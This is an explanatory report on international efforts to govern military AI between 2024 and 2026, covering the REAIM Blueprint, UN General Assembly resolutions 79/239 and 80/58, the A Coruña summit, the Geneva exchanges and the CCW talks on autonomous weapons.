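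China's preference for the UN is not a fixed rule, since it has signed AI declarations at summits outside the UN. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, China signed the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, declined to sign the one from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and signed again in Paris in 2025. The May summit dealt with civilian AI, so there was no nuclear clause for China to object to. China's refusals at both Seoul summits would also fit a reluctance to give a diplomatic success to Yoon's government, which had moved closer to Washington, but two summits are thin evidence for that.

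China probably objected more to the forum and its sponsors than to the text, though it may have been somewhat uneasy about the breadth of the nuclear clause. It still engaged with the subject. Rosen recalls that Chinese representatives at one of the breakout sessions privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, one of the cases the Blueprint's principles are meant to cover.

### What critics and defenders said

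Rosen called the Blueprint's principles the "lowest common denominator" of what governments could agree on. On *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), a Just Security podcast recorded that week, she called them "quite banal" and found it disappointing that about a third of the governments present had not endorsed even these. The Blueprint had also lost China's support, although weak texts are usually defended as a way to attract more states.

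Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute defended the slow pace, telling Lee that the Blueprint was "an incremental step forward" and that going too fast would risk discouraging many countries from taking part. A stricter text might have lost more states, so the number that stayed out doesn't prove him wrong. But it suggests that weak wording is not enough to bring everyone in, especially if some governments object to the forum itself.

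The ICRC's Alexi Drew was less patient, saying that experts at the summit were measuring progress in years while companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" that needed regulation. Supporters of REAIM see the presence of companies as one of its strengths. According to The Korea Times, Mike Baylor, the chief digital and AI officer of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin, sat on the opening panel and said that manufacturers, policymakers and users had to build guardrails together. Rosen, too, considered the summit an important model for cooperation between government and industry.

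Both views have merit. Developers know how their systems fail, and no rule on testing will work without them, but they also have an interest in rules that keep their products on the market. The summit format allowed them to give their views more than to make decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws partly on his observation of REAIM summits and concludes that states still make the decisions in such forums, from setting the agenda to negotiating and implementing commitments. Cho said in his closing speech that the Blueprint contained the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society, which describes the discussions more accurately than the drafting.

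The Blueprint's scope also counted in its favour. Rosen thought the debate had focused for too long on autonomous weapons, and she was encouraged that participants in Seoul increasingly agreed. She also argued that non-binding instruments might do more in practice than new law, citing the policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct that governments developed for drone warfare. The comparison only partly supports the Blueprint. Rules of engagement are non-binding between states, but a soldier who breaks them answers to a commander. The Blueprint creates no such accountability until a government turns it into its own orders.

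For that reason Rosen wanted governments to publish their policies on military AI, declassify parts of their legal reviews, and agree on how international law applies to particular uses. Outsiders could check these steps, so they would be useful tests of whether an endorsement had any effect.

Harjani's commentary of January 2025 made the most practical criticism. He accepted that the Blueprint was an important step in building norms, but wrote that it contained no guidance on implementation, no institution to carry the work on and no commitment of resources. He proposed three remedies:

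- working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the five co-hosts
- a wider mandate for REAIM's Global Commission, with money from the states that had endorsed
- permanent regional consultations, which governments might be more willing to fund than a global body over which they have less influence

When he wrote, REAIM had announced neither a host nor a date for its next summit.

### How Brekelmans and Cho replied

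Discussing the missing endorsements with Lee, Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that realistically "we will never have the whole world on board". He called what to do about states that do not comply "a complicated dilemma" that the participants should discuss. In a post on X that DW quoted, he wrote that principles and agreements were necessary "to confront countries that break rules".

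This is a reasonable case for norms that some powers reject. Governments have often used standards to criticise states that never accepted them. But such criticism requires a clear standard, and it would be hard to prove that a state had violated "appropriate human involvement". Brekelmans was also wary of too much restraint. He told the roundtable that for armed forces, "not deploying an AI system can also come at high costs", and wanted trained teams to weigh those costs against the risks.

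Cho responded to doubts about the Blueprint's substance in his closing speech, calling it a "foundation" and saying "this is just the beginning". He promised to translate its principles into concrete actions and develop measures for implementation, and said the results would depend on "the level of our commitment". He thereby conceded much of what Harjani later criticised, although he named no budget or deadline. He did not mention the governments that had not endorsed the Blueprint.

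Cho spoke of the "unequivocal support of more than 60 countries". The number was correct, but "unequivocal" is harder to defend because the Blueprint's wording was loose enough for states to agree on it without agreeing on what it required. The support was also not permanent. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul but is missing from the list of endorsers that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published for the 2026 summit.

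## From Seoul to the United Nations, October 2024 to December 2026

On 6 November 2024, eight weeks after the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands won the first UN vote on military AI as a whole. The vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and votes on drafts before the full General Assembly does. An Assembly resolution of this kind is a non-binding recommendation, but every member state can vote on it and no single state can block it.

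### Why the two countries went to the General Assembly

About a third of the governments at the REAIM summit in Seoul had not endorsed the Blueprint, and Russia was not invited. Some of the governments that held back wanted any norms to come from the UN. South Korea's delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted to bring many countries into the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the draft.

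The Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* traced the initiative to the 2023 Call to Action and noted that the United States and China had already submitted resolutions on civilian AI. It also said the new resolution laid the foundation for norms "that countries must follow", which overstates what the resolution can do.

The Korean Mission to the UN's *First resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) describes the resolution as building on the momentum of the two summits in Seoul that year. Neither the mission's note nor the UN's account of the meeting mentions Cho. He was the minister responsible and had promised in Seoul to turn the Blueprint into concrete actions, but diplomats in New York presented the draft, so it is safer to credit the work to his ministry than to him.

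### What resolution 79/239 does

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) has nine operative paragraphs, two of which contain most of its substance.

In the first paragraph, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The stages it lists run from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. The early stages matter because many faults in targeting software arise long before an attack, for example when a company chooses the training data. However, the Assembly says only that the law applies "to matters governed by it", so a state can accept this and still maintain that no existing rule covers the choice of training data.

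In the seventh paragraph, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them within a year, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This avoided overlap with the work of the CCW expert group and directed attention to uses such as decision-support systems. In most of the other paragraphs, the Assembly encourages states to hold discussions and to help developing countries voluntarily.

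The resolution is less detailed than the Blueprint. It explains "responsible" in one line, as including AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and complies with international law. It mentions human control over the use of force only as an example of a safeguard, and it omits nuclear weapons, which the Blueprint covered.

The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full General Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly's vote summary does not name the states, but Russia later confirmed that it had opposed the resolution, and the other vote against was almost certainly North Korea's. By then South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon over his declaration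 of martial law, but this evidently did not disrupt the work in New York.

Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted in favour. This was consistent with its endorsement of the Blueprint. China had declined to endorse the Blueprint in September, but in the committee it neither opposed the Dutch and South Korean draft, which covered much the same subject, nor abstained. It therefore either voted in favour or did not vote.

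### The Secretary-General's report and Cho's departure

Secretary-General António Guterres published the report in June 2025. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn views from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them.

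States told Guterres that AI could improve speed and precision but also shorten the time available for targeting decisions. Many thought the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. Guterres recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. His report also recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, including REAIM, were useful but risked fragmenting the effort.

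Cho Tae-yul left office on 18 July 2025, six weeks after the report came out and shortly after Lee Jae Myung succeeded Yoon as president. Cho Hyun replaced him as foreign minister, and the ministry continued the work.

### The Global Commission's report, September 2025

South Korea, a member of the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025, convened a high-level Council debate on AI and international peace and security on 24 September 2025. Around 80 states and observers took part. The debate was not meant to reach a decision, but it gave REAIM's Global Commission a prominent place to launch its report, *Responsible by Design*.

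The commission had worked on the report for 18 months, according to its secretariat, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The commission's task under the REAIM process was to make short- and long-term recommendations to governments and others. WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reported that Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, presented the guidelines and called for a binding agreement that humans must stay in control of any use of nuclear weapons. His proposal went much further than what the Blueprint had asked for.

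The Assembly's next votes showed how hard it would be to reach such an agreement. On 1 December 2025 it adopted, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, a separate resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. All three had endorsed the Blueprint and had promised in 2022 to maintain human control over their own nuclear decisions. The vote does not prove that they had changed their minds about human control, since they may have objected to other parts of the text, which refers to the "total elimination of nuclear weapons", but it suggests they were unwilling to accept a demand for human control from the Assembly.

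### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

On the same day, the Assembly adopted the second Dutch and South Korean resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The main new element was a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry. It was to be an "informal exchange" without power to negotiate. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000. In the committee's debate on 6 November, the Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

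The United States objected even to this. Its delegate said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that trying to determine AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Since the meeting itself could decide nothing, the United States was objecting to where the process might lead. The sponsors had declined to name an endpoint, so they could not easily rule out UN control.

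The delegate added that Washington welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. China's position is almost the reverse. It had declined to endorse the Blueprint, but Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that China voted for resolution 80/58. This vote strengthens the case that its objection in Seoul was mainly to the forum.

India also voted in favour, although it had not endorsed either REAIM document. It abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. The UN process was therefore gaining support from large states that REAIM had failed to win over, while losing the support of the United States.

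Several states objected to the word "responsible". Russia called it part of an "exclusively Western approach" with criteria unknown to international humanitarian law. Iran thought it ambiguous and restrictive. Mexico voted for the resolution but objected that states had never agreed on what the word means, and was concerned about resistance to clear references to human control. Egypt, one of the states that helped the sponsors prepare the text, also wanted stronger language on control. Cho had asked the Seoul summit to break down what "responsible" meant. Fourteen months later, states still had not agreed on an answer, and the sponsors were still losing goodwill as a result, including among states that voted with them.

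### The A Coruña summit, February 2026

REAIM postponed its third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, when Spain hosted it in A Coruña. "Pathways to Action", the summit's outcome document (REAIM, 2026), opens with the statement that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". It lists benefits, such as less danger to soldiers and better protection of civilians, before risks.

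Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsers, 16 fewer than the Blueprint had. The list includes thirteen of the fifteen Blueprint endorsers that journalists and analysts had named, all but the United States and Brunei. All five hosts of the Seoul summit endorsed the new document, as did Pakistan and Ukraine. But 28 of the 45 endorsers are European, even without counting Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye, while seven are from Africa or Latin America. This leaves REAIM more exposed to the old criticism that it is a Western project.

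Washington's objection to UN control, the explanation it gave in November, does not account for the absence of the United States from the list, because REAIM is outside the UN and its documents are not binding. A general dislike of multilateral commitments on AI would better explain both decisions. Just Security notes, however, that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role.

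| State | Blueprint, 2024 | Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Resolution 80/58, 2025 | A Coruña document, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | In favour | Against | Not on Spain's list |
| China | Did not endorse | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee | In favour | Not on Spain's list |
| India | Did not endorse, according to one source | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee | In favour | Not on Spain's list |
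| Israel | Did not endorse | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee | Against | Not on Spain's list |
| Russia | Not invited | Against | Against | Not invited |

### The Geneva exchanges, June 2026

The meeting that resolution 80/58 had called for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants heard about the American use of Maven in Iran earlier that year. Many speakers warned that faster decisions left less time for human judgement and made escalation and civilian deaths more likely.

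They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these, but largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly should do next.

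The United States did not attend, but Russia did and submitted a working paper. Its delegation called REAIM "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The complaint about exclusion has some basis. But Russia also opposed any binding measures and proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission instead, which includes all member states and works by consensus, so Russia could block any outcome there. The commission could not meet formally on the subject in 2026 because the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on its agenda.

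China supported a new UN process and criticised the United States, which was absent, for weak oversight of its AI companies. A vote for more talks does little to limit a military power, but Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would soon constrain its own forces.

Most states at the meeting wanted a permanent UN process, and many favored an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as the design of responsible systems or measures to build confidence between rival armed forces.

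### The third resolution, autumn 2026

That autumn, South Korea and the Netherlands brought their third resolution to the First Committee, which approved it on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, according to Nguyen (2026) in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website. In the committee's first vote on the subject, in 2024, 165 states voted in favour.

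The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This seems to mean something more regular than the three days in Geneva but more cautious than the working group that many states had wanted. Caution would make sense, since the committee voted before the CCW states had decided the future of their own talks.

The 30 October vote on the resolution was only the committee stage, although Nguyen writes that the UN "has adopted" it. It is not clear whether the full Assembly has voted. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported in Korean on 4 December that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, a subject that also goes through the First Committee. In 2025 the Assembly dealt with more than 60 of the committee's texts in one meeting. The military AI resolution may well have passed along with the Chinese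 one, but CGTN does not mention it.

### The US declaration and the CCW talks

The United States has suspended work on its Political Declaration, according to Just Security, despite considerable support for it among like-minded states. The signatories can still follow the declaration's ten measures on their own, but the United States no longer organises their meetings.

The CCW expert group has moved further. In early September 2026 it agreed by consensus on a document that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons, which the Dutch government called a significant breakthrough (The Hague Insider, *Consensus in Geneva*, 2026). A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group. However, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and deleted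 a requirement that forces operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

The treaty's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. They agreed to continue work on regulations until 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks still concern only autonomous weapons.

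### Whether many forums help or scatter the effort

Just Security argues that the overlap between these efforts has itself become a problem. Diplomats already have to attend UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and small delegations cannot follow everything. States also delay work in one forum while they wait for another. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that scheduled no new meetings, and Bruun and colleagues infer that states were waiting for the CCW group to finish. In October 2026 the sponsors of the military AI resolutions faced a similar choice between starting something new before the CCW conference and losing a year.

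The organisers of REAIM would probably reply that their summits serve a different purpose. The summits give companies and academics a larger role than most UN bodies do, and can discuss uses of AI that the CCW group leaves out. Some division of labour also exists in Geneva, where the same diplomats often follow both autonomous weapons and military AI. Bruun and colleagues think this may have been one reason to hold the 2026 exchanges there rather than in New York.

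Separate forums also offer some protection against a veto. If states had moved all their work on military AI to the Disarmament Commission, as Russia suggested, the United States could have stopped them from discussing it formally in 2026. Russia and Belarus both argue for using existing bodies, and the ones they prefer work by consensus. Concern about duplication is reasonable, but a government that wants less done on military AI can also use it as an argument.

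Just Security favors a UN working group that would act as a "center of gravity" while other forums continue. It suggests that the sponsors could attract Washington and Moscow by requiring consensus for any outcome. That might persuade both governments to take part, but it would give the new group the same weakness as the CCW talks. A single forum would save diplomats time but would not remove the main obstacle, which is the strongest military powers' disagreement about whether they want rules and who should write them.

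They do sometimes support work that involves no rules for states. The UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva during the June exchanges. Its director, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the institute announced another forum on military AI, along with voluntary guidelines for industry.

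That puts some pressure on REAIM, which specialised in bringing companies and governments together. Kenya announced at the June exchanges that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security suggests that the organisers use the Nairobi summit to give poorer countries better access to the companies that build the technology.
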